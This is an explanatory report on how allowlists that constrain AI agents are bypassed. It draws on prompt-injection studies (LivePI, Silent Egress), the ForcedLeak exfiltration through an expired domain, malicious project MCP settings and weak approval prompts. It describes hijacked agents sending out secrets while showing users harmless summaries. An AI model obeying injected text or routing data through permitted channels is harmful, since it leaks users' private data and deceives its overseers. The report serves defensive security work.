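# How allowlists that constrain AI agents get poisoned or gamed

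## What an allowlist does when an agent is hijacked

An allowlist is a list of permitted things, such as websites, programs or bank accounts, and the system that applies it refuses everything else. Administrators have long used allowlists to control email, network traffic and the software on office computers, and they now use them for AI agents too. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as browsing the web, running commands on a computer, sending messages or making payments. PromptArmor, a security firm, wrote in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) that every major agent vendor offers some form of website allowlist.

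Agents read text from strangers while they work, and some of that text can trick them into serving an attacker. An allowlist is meant to limit what an agent can do after it has been tricked, but it does not prevent the trick.

### How attackers hijack an agent

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe an agent as a language model connected to external tools, external data sources, a memory and a way to plan. The agent is meant to run without constant human intervention. The agencies warn that each of these components gives an attacker another place to start.

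Hijacking usually starts with prompt injection: text in a page, email or file that a model reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may well follow it. He compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ran as a database command. Developers largely fixed SQL injection by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's request and the stranger's document as one run of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fixed in the same way, and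 he advises developers to concentrate on fixed, non-AI safeguards that constrain what the system can do. An allowlist is one such safeguard.

Better models help, but they had not removed the problem by the spring of 2026. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the OpenClaw agent on a real virtual machine, with test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tried 169 attacks on each of five recent models. The attacks aimed, for example, to steal private information, switch off the firewall or send money from the wallet. The success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have come out since, and their rates may differ. Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

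A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It is most useful to a thief if it can send private data to someone who should not have it, which security researchers call exfiltration. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to communicate with the outside. Most useful office agents need the first two. An allowlist of websites is meant to limit outside communication without removing it.

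### Allowlists and blocklists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *allowlist* defines the term as a documented list of specific elements that a policy allows. NIST defines a blocklist as the same kind of list, but of elements that a policy blocks. Older documents call them whitelists and blacklists. An allowlist refuses anything that nobody has thought about yet, whereas a blocklist lets it through.

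The *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) contrasts allowlists with antivirus software, which blocks known bad programs and permits all others. An allowlist permits only known good programs, so it can stop malware that no one has seen before. The same reasoning applies to an agent's web traffic, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes and no blocklist will have it on its first day. David C likewise warns against filters that look for known attack phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

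An allowlist also blocks harmless things that nobody thought to include. Somebody has to keep adding to it, and any addition can be a mistake.

### The four working parts

An attacker can target any of the four parts of a working allowlist: the entries, the comparison, the enforcement point, and whoever can edit the list.

An entry is one item on the list, such as a domain, a command or a payment address. Some entries are wildcards, which match many names, such as every subdomain of a cloud provider.

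The comparison is the rule that determines whether a requested action matches an entry. It has to specify details that are easy to overlook, such as whether an entry for a company's domain also covers its subdomains, and whether permitting a command also permits every option that could be added to it.

The enforcement point is the software that makes the comparison and permits or refuses the action. Some enforcement points can also pause the action until a person or a second system approves it. The software's location matters because a rule in the model's own instructions is only more input to the model, which the attacker's text may override. A separate program applies the rule whatever the model has read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a program for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer that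 can reach the internet only through a proxy server outside it. The proxy checks which domain each command tries to reach and prompts the user about new ones.

An enforcement point can only stop requests that pass through it. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the sandbox's domain list covers shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It does not limit the agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules, or local MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol and run with the user's full access. The sandbox is also off by default. A user who has written a careful list of domains could easily overestimate what it covers.

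Finally, someone can edit the list, and anyone who can add an entry can undo the protection the other three parts provide. One definition of whitelisting in the NIST glossary makes editing part of the defence, pairing refusal by default with a clear and timely process for adding exceptions. The six agencies want developers to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

### The kinds of list that agents use

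An allowlist of sites controls where an agent can fetch data and where it can send data. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has no internet access by default when it runs in the cloud. A user who turns access on can limit it to listed domains, and can also limit it to the types of web request that normally only read data, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. An allowlist of commands similarly controls which programs the agent can run on the computer.

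The six agencies recommend keeping an approved list of third-party tools and their versions, including MCP servers, and regularly checking that each is still secure. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before such a tool takes an action that the tool's own description marks as destructive. This safeguard depends on the description being honest, so it complements a list of trusted tools but cannot replace one.

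A payee list names the accounts to which an agent may send money, and a list of people names those who may give it orders. The LivePI results show that attackers can get around a list of people when software applies it inconsistently. Zhao and colleagues posted malicious requests in group chats that included the agent. All 15 of these attacks succeeded with all five models, even when the attacker's account had never paired with the agent and so could not message it directly. The researchers found that the attacks worked because the software gave messages from any group member the same label as the user's own when it passed them to the model. OpenClaw restricted who could write to it in private, but the group chat bypassed that restriction.

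### An office agent before and after a hijack

A small firm might use an office agent to read the invoices its suppliers email, check them against the firm's records and pay them. The agent takes orders only from the bookkeeper.

- It may reach three sites: the firm's online accounting service, the tax authority's site, where it looks up suppliers' registration numbers, and a file-sharing service where some suppliers leave their invoices.
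- It may run five commands, which list a folder, extract the text of a PDF, search files for a word, move a file, and download a file.
- It may pay two suppliers, a paper merchant and a cleaning company. Each entry holds a name and an account number.

An invoice arrives with hidden text, and the model treats that text as an instruction, so the agent is now working for whoever wrote the invoice. Zhao and colleagues' email attacks succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker, because sending another invoice takes almost no effort. The table shows how the enforcement point would respond to some of the actions the agent might try.

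| What the hijacked agent tries | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send the customer list to a site that the attacker registered yesterday | Refused | The site has no entry |
| Install a new program | Refused | None of the five commands does this |
| Pay the attacker's own account | Refused | The account has no entry |
| Download a file from an unknown site | Refused | The command has an entry but the site has none |
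| Upload the customer list to a stranger's folder on the file-sharing service | Permitted | The site has an entry |
| Pay the cleaning company three times for one job | Permitted | The payee has an entry, and the list holds no amounts |
| Search the firm's files for passwords | Permitted | The command has an entry |
| Move unpaid invoices to a folder where nobody looks | Permitted | The command has an entry |
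| Tell the bookkeeper that all went well | Permitted | No list covers the agent's answers |

The refusals block the simplest ways of stealing data and money, however thoroughly the invoice has misled the model. The permitted actions are all things the agent might need to do on an ordinary day, or close variants of them. Removing their allowlist entries would stop the agent from paying invoices at all.

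*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) finds a similar division in applications built on language models. It reports that refusal by default and lists of trusted destinations can keep an agent from reaching a company's internal servers, but do less against attacks that stay inside the application, such as tampering with a database the agent already uses.

Harm done through permitted actions is also hard to notice. The six agencies describe a scenario similar to the office example. A firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because in the records this looks like a trusted agent's normal activity.

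### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay tested the refusals directly in *Silent Egress* (egress is outgoing network traffic). They wanted to know how often a hostile web page could make an agent send out secrets without the user noticing.

The researchers built an agent on a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, and placed sensitive data where the model could see it. In every run, the user made the same harmless request to summarise a web page. The software automatically fetched the page and passed its text to the model. The researchers varied three things: where the hostile instruction appeared on the page (the title, the description, the body or the text of a link), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction called for the data whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, with no defences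 in place.

Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of these successful attacks, the user got a harmless-looking summary, and a safety check of only that final answer would have found nothing wrong. The agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 further runs with ordinary pages, so the hostile text was the cause.

A separate test compared defences over 30 runs each, with the instruction in the body of the page. Without any defence, every run leaked data. When the model's instructions included a firm warning that web content is data and never a command, 66.7% of runs still leaked. Marking the web page as untrusted text made no difference on its own, and combining the two measures left 56.7% of runs leaking. The researchers then tried an allowlist of four domains with exact matching, so that an entry did not cover its subdomains. The model still tried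 to send the data in all 30 runs, but nothing leaked because the enforcement point blocked it every time.

The design made a result of zero almost certain, because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that no sensible list would include, and an exact comparison always refuses a name that is not on the list. The more informative finding is that the agent remained hijacked throughout. If the attacker had asked for something the list permitted, this defence would not have stopped the agent from doing it.

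The 88.1% figure needs more caution because the researchers acknowledge that their set-up favours the attacker, with one small model, minimal instructions and the secrets in plain view. They suspect that larger models could be even more exposed, since those models follow instructions more reliably. The much lower rates in LivePI suggest otherwise, although the attacks and agents were too different for a strict comparison. The allowlist result hardly depends on any of this, because the check is the same whatever the model has read and however capable it is.

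Lan and colleagues also explain why a working company would find this harder than they did. An attacker can break into a legitimate site on the list or take over an abandoned subdomain. Some trusted sites will redirect a visitor to any address, so a request can start at a listed domain and end somewhere else. Lan and colleagues don't think asking the user to approve every request solves the problem, because it removes much of the benefit of having an agent, and few users can tell whether a request described as a routine connection test is genuine.

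### Names, contents and owners

These methods work because an allowlist compares names. When the office agent uploads a document to the file-sharing service, the enforcement point checks that the service is on the list. Unless someone adds rules about what a request may contain, it cannot determine whether the document is an invoice or the customer list, or whether the folder belongs to a supplier or a thief. PromptArmor therefore advises companies to assume that a hijacked agent will use any domain they list, and to add only those the job requires.

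The enforcement point also cannot verify who is currently behind a name. Sedgewick and colleagues describe the simplest case, a list that identifies programs by file name. If an attacker replaces a listed program with a malicious one and keeps the file name, the computer will run it. They recommend identifying programs by the publisher's digital signature together with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

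That remedy suits a program, which should stay exactly the same until its publisher issues a new version. It is much harder to apply to the entries on the office agent's other lists. The file-sharing service changes whenever a customer adds a document, so a fingerprint of its contents would be out of date within seconds. An account number stays the same, but it doesn't show who controls the account.

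## How entries get onto the list

An enforcement point cannot verify who is behind a name, so someone has to judge whether a site or program deserves trust before its name goes on the list. Security staff make some of these judgements, and others are made by the product's vendor, a developer in the middle of a task, whoever wrote the settings file in a downloaded project, or a language model.

It is easiest to see how entries get onto an allowlist in coding agents, because their vendors publish detailed documentation. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot all keep allowlists but fill them in different ways. Copilot is several products, including a cloud agent that runs on GitHub's servers, a command-line tool called Copilot CLI, and an assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor.

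### Lists that come with the product

A vendor's default list takes effect without anyone asking the customer. GitHub turns on a firewall and a "recommended allowlist" by default for Copilot's cloud agent. The list covers the usual sources of operating system software, the package registries of a dozen programming languages, the organisations that issue website certificates, and a few other download sites. Most programs depend on libraries from such places, so an agent that couldn't reach them would struggle to build or test code.

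Outsiders cannot edit this list, but GitHub publishes it, so attackers can study it. Any weak entry affects every customer who kept the default. For example, PromptArmor warns that anyone with a free account can publish on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

When OpenAI's Codex runs on a user's own computer, its commands have no network access by default, and its domain filter starts with an empty list. However, network access and the filter have separate switches. According to OpenAI, a user who turns on network access but forgets the filter gives those commands unrestricted access.

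Vendors also choose some commands to allow by default. Claude Code has a built-in set of commands that it treats as read-only, such as those for listing a folder or searching a file, and it normally runs them without asking. According to Anthropic, users can't remove a command from the set, but they can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask first. VS Code has a similar set. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that in Copilot sessions the software may approve a read-only command before it checks the user's rules. A rule that requires approval for that command may therefore have no effect.

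### Entries that an administrator adds

An administrator decides what goes on the list for a whole organisation, often because a developer has asked for access to something. The administrator enters a domain in a settings page or file, which doesn't show who else can publish under that domain. In one of PromptArmor's examples, a developer needs a single storage folder at a cloud provider, and the company lists a wildcard that covers all the provider's customers. An attacker can then exploit the entry by becoming a customer too, without having to persuade the administrator of anything.

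Organisation administrators may also have less control than they expect. GitHub first let them manage the cloud agent's firewall across all their repositories (projects' stores of code) in April 2026 (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). By default, each setting still leaves the decision to the individual repository. Repository administrators can also add their own entries by default, and GitHub combines these with the organisation's list. A repository could therefore allow thirty domains even if the organisation's security team listed only ten.

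In Claude Code, an organisation's managed settings override everyone else's, but most lists are merged, so each settings file can add entries and none can remove another's. An administrator who wants the company's short allowlist to replace developers' longer ones has to turn on a further setting, which makes the company's file the only source of permission rules. However, a rule that denies an action at any level overrides a rule that allows it at any other.

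According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, the command rules that administrators enforce in Codex can forbid a command or require a prompt, but cannot allow a command. Administrators can also list approved MCP servers. Codex then enables a server only if its name and its identity (the command that starts it, or its web address) both match an entry, which stops an unapproved server from getting enabled just by using an approved name.

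Business customers can store these rules on OpenAI's service, and Codex downloads them when a user signs in. If the download fails and the computer has no valid saved copy, Codex runs without them. Companies that can't accept this can install the rules on the computer itself.

### Settings that arrive with a project

Programmers often share an agent's settings by putting a file in the project's folder, so everyone who copies the project gets the same allowlist entries. This is convenient for a team, but it also lets a stranger propose what an agent may do on the computer of anyone who copies their project.

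Claude Code ignores a project's allow entries until the user accepts a dialog about trusting the folder. The dialog lists the entries so the user can read them first. Rules that only restrict the agent apply immediately. Codex likewise skips a project's settings and command rules unless the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*. Both tools ask at an awkward moment, when the user has just opened the project to work on it and is probably thinking about the code rather than permissions.

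Two advisories in October 2026 concerned agents that failed to put this question properly. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, describes both.

- **JetBrains Junie CLI.** JetBrains makes programming tools, and Junie CLI is its command-line agent. Before version 26.8.3, an untrusted project's list of MCP servers could make Junie run code on the user's computer. JetBrains fixed this in 26.8.3 and published no further detail.
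- **Z.ai ZCode.** Version 3.11.2.6792 of this coding agent connected to every MCP server named in a project's settings as soon as the user opened the project, without asking. Where an entry described a server that runs locally, ZCode started the program that the entry named. In the finder's demonstration, a misleading tool description also got the agent to send the user's ZCode login details to an outside server. The advisory leaves it unclear whether later versions fix the flaw.

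Both flaws have a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. Cornelißen points out that neither required bypassing an approval, because there was none. The software treated an entry in the project's file as consent. The user only decided to open a folder, and few people would think of that as choosing which programs to run.

Other products have had related flaws. VS Code did not properly check a value in the file that lists MCP servers, so opening a malicious project could run an attacker's code (Zero Day Initiative, *Microsoft Visual Studio Code mcp.json Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, 2026). Tenable (2026), a security company, found another flaw in the software that runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub. The software approved all of a project's MCP servers in advance and read the list of servers from the version of the project that an outside contributor had submitted.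 An attacker could therefore propose a change and also supply the tool servers for the agent reviewing it. Anthropic has fixed this flaw.

Automated runs are generally a harder case because nobody is present to answer a question. When Claude Code runs without a user, it skips a project's allow entries unless someone has already marked the folder as trusted. But it loads the project's MCP servers without asking, according to Cornelißen, who advises particular care when such runs handle strangers' code.

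### Which setting wins

Several people can write entries for the same agent, so each product needs rules for combining them. The table summarises documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Microsoft had online between May and November 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do by default | Run read-only commands; on individual and team plans, a second model reviews riskier actions | Read, edit and run commands in the project folder, without network access | Cloud agent: reach sites on the recommended list. VS Code: run common read-only commands |
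| Where a user's lasting approval of a command goes | A local file for that project | A personal file that covers all projects | Copilot CLI: a personal file, with separate entries for each project |
| Order of settings, strongest first | Organisation; command line; personal file for the project; shared project file; personal file for all projects | Command line; profile; trusted project's file; personal file; system file; built-in defaults. The organisation's requirements limit all of these | Cloud agent: organisation, then repository |
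| How entries from different levels combine | They add up, but any refusal wins | The strictest matching command rule wins | Cloud agent: they add up |

In both Claude Code and Codex, settings in a project's file override the user's general preferences. Teams need this so that everyone works the same way. It also makes the question about trusting a folder very important, because answering yes lets the project's author override the user's own defaults.

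### The user's click on "don't ask again"

When an agent tries to do something that no entry covers, the software can ask the user. Claude Code's prompt shows the command and a short description. The user can approve the command once, approve it and all later commands that begin the same way, or refuse. Some prompts also let the user hand later decisions to a second model.

The lasting approval creates an entry, and where the entry applies depends on the product. Claude Code saves it for the current project. Codex saves it in the user's personal file, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, and matching commands then run outside the sandbox without a prompt. In Copilot CLI, an approved command counts only for the current project, but an approved web domain counts for every session, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*. For example, someone who approves a domain while working on a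 hobby project has also approved it for their employer's code.

An outsider who hijacks the agent can influence this choice, because the agent picks which command to ask about and when. A request can look like part of the job but create an entry that covers much more. Microsoft notes that approving the opening words of a command also approves whatever details follow them. Anthropic tries to limit the problem by offering "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the entry would allow. If a command has several parts, Claude Code saves a separate entry for each part that needs approval, up to five.

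Some approval dialogs have not shown users everything they were approving. Oasis Security's *Envade* describes a flaw in the VS Code dialog for installing an MCP server. The dialog showed only some of the settings it was about to save, so an attacker could hide harmful ones among the rest. Even a user who read every line on the screen would have approved them. VS Code 1.119.1 fixed the flaw.

### How often people say yes

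Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier Anthropic figure, discussed in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93%. Anthropic gives no sample size or period for the 97%, and the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do read and object when the question seems worth their time.

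Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a practice environment. For each tester, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

These numbers call for caution. Anthropic used them to promote a feature that replaces the prompts. The testers had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, although they knew they were being evaluated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Still, 13.6% is far below what an organisation would want from a safeguard.

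In another Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber. The sample was everyone who used Claude Code interactively and had signed up after September 19, 2025. Anthropic interprets the rise as a steady build-up of trust in the text of the study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It adds that Claude Code asked about every action by default at that time, so some users may simply have been changing the settings to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unlikely to be typical.

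Entries that users write themselves are often very broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created at least one entry for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had entries for programs that run other code, such as Python. It considers these nearly equivalent because being able to run any Python code makes almost anything possible. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with an entry. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

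### Why strict lists produce tired users

A short list leaves more actions uncovered, so the user sees more prompts. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues against relying on a list of well-known sites partly because frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

The small firm's office agent is allowed to reach only one file-sharing service, but the firm's suppliers use several. Suppose the enforcement point prompts the bookkeeper for approval whenever an invoice links to a different service. In a month the bookkeeper answers a dozen prompts, all for genuine invoices. The thirteenth is for an attacker's invoice and looks the same. By then the bookkeeper may have stopped reading the prompts, or may have clicked "always allow" so often that few prompts still appear and the list has grown long.

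The firm could instead refuse everything off the list without asking. That prevents careless approvals, but the agent then fails at ordinary jobs until someone updates the list. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. People who find the upkeep too much may turn the protection off. Gusto, a payroll software company and Anthropic customer, adopted automatic review because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks entirely.

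A longer allowlist means fewer prompts for the user, but it also lets a hijacked agent do more without approval. Vendors have therefore tried to reduce prompts without asking users to write better lists, and their methods have created new ways for entries to get onto the list.

OpenAI uses a crawler to build its list of web links. The crawler records addresses that are already public, without access to anyone's conversations, and ChatGPT can open those exact addresses automatically. For any other address, the software either has the agent try a different site or warns the user. A public address is much less likely to contain the user's private data, so most ordinary links can open without prompting the user. OpenAI says that being on the list does not make a page trustworthy.

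### Proposals from past activity

Claude Code can also read the user's past sessions and suggest entries. According to gjiang-economics, in *Permission prompts*, it looks for commands and MCP tools that seem clearly safe but have caused repeated prompts, and ranks them in a list for the user to paste into a settings file. The page recommends running this feature every few weeks.

The user still decides, and reviewing one list calmly is probably better than answering forty prompts in the middle of a task. But the user sees the commands without the circumstances in which the agent ran them. The method also relies on history-based trust, treating a name as safe because it appears in past activity. Frequent use shows that an entry would save time, but it is weaker evidence that the entry is safe, particularly if users approved the earlier requests without reading them.

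An outsider could influence the proposals by influencing the sessions. If hostile text has led an agent to use the same tool repeatedly, that tool will look routine. The check for whether a command is "clearly safe" should catch the obvious cases, but the protection depends on how good that check is. Attackers can plant false trust in an agent's memory in a similar way.

### Entries that a language model writes

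Codex can draft its own allowlist entries. By default, when it needs permission to run a command outside its sandbox, it may also suggest a rule that would cover similar commands in future. The rule consists of the opening words of a command, so one that names only a program permits everything the program can do, while a longer one permits a single task. OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it.

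The agent that asks for access also words the permission. If it has been reading hostile text, an attacker may have influenced the wording. The user is the only check, and the suggestion looks to them like a convenience.

In Claude Code's auto mode, when the agent requests access for a sandboxed command to a site that isn't on the sandbox's list, it names the site, and a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews the request in place of the user. One model thus writes a temporary entry and another approves it. Codex has an optional reviewer agent that can also rule on blocked network requests, and VS Code offers a model that judges each tool call, with a warning that the model can make mistakes.

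Automated reviewers may well do better than tired people. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had let through. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, then attacked auto mode's classifier with examples built to defeat it. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned a third test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. The attackers had tuned their attempts against an older Claude model, not against any of the models tested.

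All three tests measured decisions about single actions, so they do not show whether a model can write a good lasting entry, which will also permit actions that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic seems to recognise this problem in entries that people have already written. Its auto mode suspends any entry broad enough to let a command run arbitrary code, because such a command would otherwise bypass the classifier. These entries stay in the user's settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

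## What happens when a listed name changes owner or content

An administrator looks at a site, decides to trust the company behind it and adds its domain to the allowlist. The enforcement point then compares requests with that name for as long as the entry exists. The company may later close down, sell the domain, move to another server or publish new code, but the entry stays the same.

Domains change hands easily because nobody owns one outright. A company registers a name for a fixed period, and if it doesn't renew, someone else can eventually register it. Some buyers want the trust that comes with the name. According to *Week 9*, a bulletin from Switzerland's cyber security agency, NCSC, criminals use abandoned domains to contact a firm's former customers and partners under the familiar name. The security company Infoblox estimates that a single group has spent more than $7 million on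 expired domains, according to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. Most of the group's domains support pirated sports broadcasts, and some of these also control malware.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with those records. In July 2025 the security company Noma Security found a flaw in Agentforce that attackers could use to steal data, and named it ForcedLeak. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025).

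The attack started with a web form. Salesforce customers can put a form on their own websites that adds a visitor's details to the company's records as a "lead", meaning a possible sale. Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, describes what could happen next:

1. An attacker fills in the form and hides instructions in the description field, which has room for a long text.
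2. An employee asks the agent an ordinary question about the new lead.
3. The agent reads the description and follows the hidden instructions as well as the employee's request.
4. It looks up data about leads and produces a link to an image on an outside server. The request for the image carries the data to that server.

An allowlist should have stopped the last step. Salesforce's pages had a Content Security Policy, an allowlist of the sites from which a browser may load a page's content. But as Willison explains, one entry was a wildcard for every subdomain of a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could buy that domain for as little as $5. Noma registered it, and the policy then allowed content from Noma's server. Noma told Salesforce that it had demonstrated the theft this way, and said that it could not have exfiltrated the data without getting past the policy.

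According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it on July 31. Salesforce put its main fix in place on September 8, six weeks after the report, and the case became public on September 25.

Salesforce dealt with the stale entry by taking back the expired domain and correcting its Content Security Policy, but its main fix was to restrict the agents themselves. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, Salesforce now blocks any link an agent generates unless the link's domain is on a list called Trusted URLs. The list includes Salesforce's own standard addresses by default, and each customer's administrator has to add every other domain the agents need, such as one that hosts a feedback form or a supplier's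 documentation. If the administrator forgets one, the agents' links to it stop working.

The fix is an improvement because an agent can no longer produce a link to an arbitrary site. However, it replaces one list that Salesforce had failed to maintain with thousands that its customers must maintain. The entries can be wildcards, and they apply to the customer's whole Salesforce system as well as to its agents. If an administrator adds a supplier's domain today and the supplier closes down in two years, the customer could be left with an outdated entry, as Salesforce was.

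In August 2025, Salesforce also made its agents ask for human confirmation more often before actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* gives prompt injection as the reason. The change would not have stopped ForcedLeak, in which the agent only read records and produced a link.

### How often trust outlives ownership

ForcedLeak involved one forgotten entry. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker, Sommese and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the same thing happens in systems that check who controls a domain and record the answer. None of these systems is an agent's allowlist, but their operators also have to decide how long to rely on an old check.

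| System | What control of a domain provides | When the system checks control | Records that outlived the registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central, a registry of Java packages | The right to publish packages under the domain's name | Once | 15.2% of 31,853 |
| Ethereum Name Service, older method | A readable name for a cryptocurrency wallet | Once | 23.8% of 1,882 |
| Web certificates for newly registered domains | Evidence for browsers that a site is genuine | When issuing each certificate, most of which last 90 days | About 2.7% |
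| Ethereum Name Service, newer method | A readable name for a cryptocurrency wallet | At every use | None |

The two systems that check only once have by far the highest rates. With most allowlists, too, the administrator checks a site when adding it and may never check again. The rates don't predict those for allowlists, because people who experiment with cryptocurrency names probably abandon domains more readily than an accounting service would. The method also undercounts, because it can't detect a domain sold without a lapse in registration.

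The Maven Central result matters because coding agents install packages from such registries. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found 214 cases in which new package versions appeared under a domain's name after the domain had lapsed and someone had registered it again. They did not establish that any of these versions was malicious. A developer can keep publishing after letting a domain lapse, but a program that downloads updates automatically can't distinguish this developer from a stranger who has bought the domain and taken over the name. Maven Central reviews such takeovers manually, and its operator, Sonatype, said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts with expired domains. The researchers still found publishing activity under such names as late as 2026.

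### Across Protocol and the hijacked registration

An entry can also become dangerous while the rightful owner is still paying for the domain. Across Protocol runs a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. At about 18:45 UTC on November 10, 2026, attackers took control of its web address. According to *Across Protocol Domain Hijack Drains Wallets on Real Site* (Stone, 2026), which draws on reporting by Cointelegraph, people who typed the correct address landed on a copy of the site that asked their wallets to sign permissions and then emptied them. Across recovered the address the next day and promised to repay everyone affected.

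The attackers deceived Across's registrar, Namecheap, according to Maldonado (2026) in *El secuestro del dominio de Across expone la seguridad de DeFi*. They did not break Across's code. Maldonado puts the losses at about $350,000 on six blockchain networks, an estimate by the security firm GoPlus that Across had not confirmed when Stone wrote on November 12.

CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites* describes attacks on at least a dozen sites besides Across on October 30 and 31. The attackers changed the sites' records in DNS, which translates domain names into the network addresses of servers. One of the victims, Kintsu, traced its hijack to the registrar level, but investigators had not confirmed that the attacks shared a cause. Kintsu also warned that some visitors might still reach the malicious site after the repair, because computers keep old DNS answers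 for a while.

The reported victims were people using their own wallets. An agent with Across's domain on its allowlist would have been no better protected, because the domain it requested would have matched the entry exactly. An administrator who checked the domain that morning would have found nothing wrong.

### Cursor and the approval that survived a change

The program behind an approved name can also change. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can start MCP servers named in a project's settings file. It asked the user to approve each new server, unlike the products in the October 2026 advisories, which started them without asking. But Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied the approval only to the server's name, so if someone later changed the command behind that name, Cursor ran the new command without asking again.

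A malicious team member could therefore add a harmless server to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a harmful one, which would run every time the colleague opened the project. The attacker needed permission to edit the project or access to the victim's computer, according to Cursor's advisory in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). This requirement limits who could carry out the attack, but large projects have many contributors, and a criminal may steal one of their accounts.

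The researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on July 16, 2025. Cursor released a fix on July 29, in version 1.3. Charikov and colleagues tested the fix and found that any change to a server's settings, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt.

A change of owner can have the same effect as a change of settings. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues mention a buyer who acquired a company whose plugins for WordPress, the website software, had more than 20,000 active installations. The buyer then published new versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way into the sites that used them. The plugins kept their names, and the websites' owners had approved them before the sale.

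### Maintenance measures

Each way of maintaining an allowlist protects against different kinds of change. The table lists judgements of how five measures would have performed in the three main cases.

| Measure | Expired Salesforce domain | Across hijack | Changed server in Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date for each entry | Probably caught at the next review | Missed | Caught late, when the approval expired |
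| Named owner for each entry | Caught only if the owner checked | Could limit the harm once news spread | Missed |
| Monitoring of registrations | Caught before anyone could buy the domain | Perhaps caught within hours | Missed |
| Removal of unused entries | Probably caught | Missed | Missed |
| Approval tied to a fingerprint of the content | Missed | Impractical | Caught |

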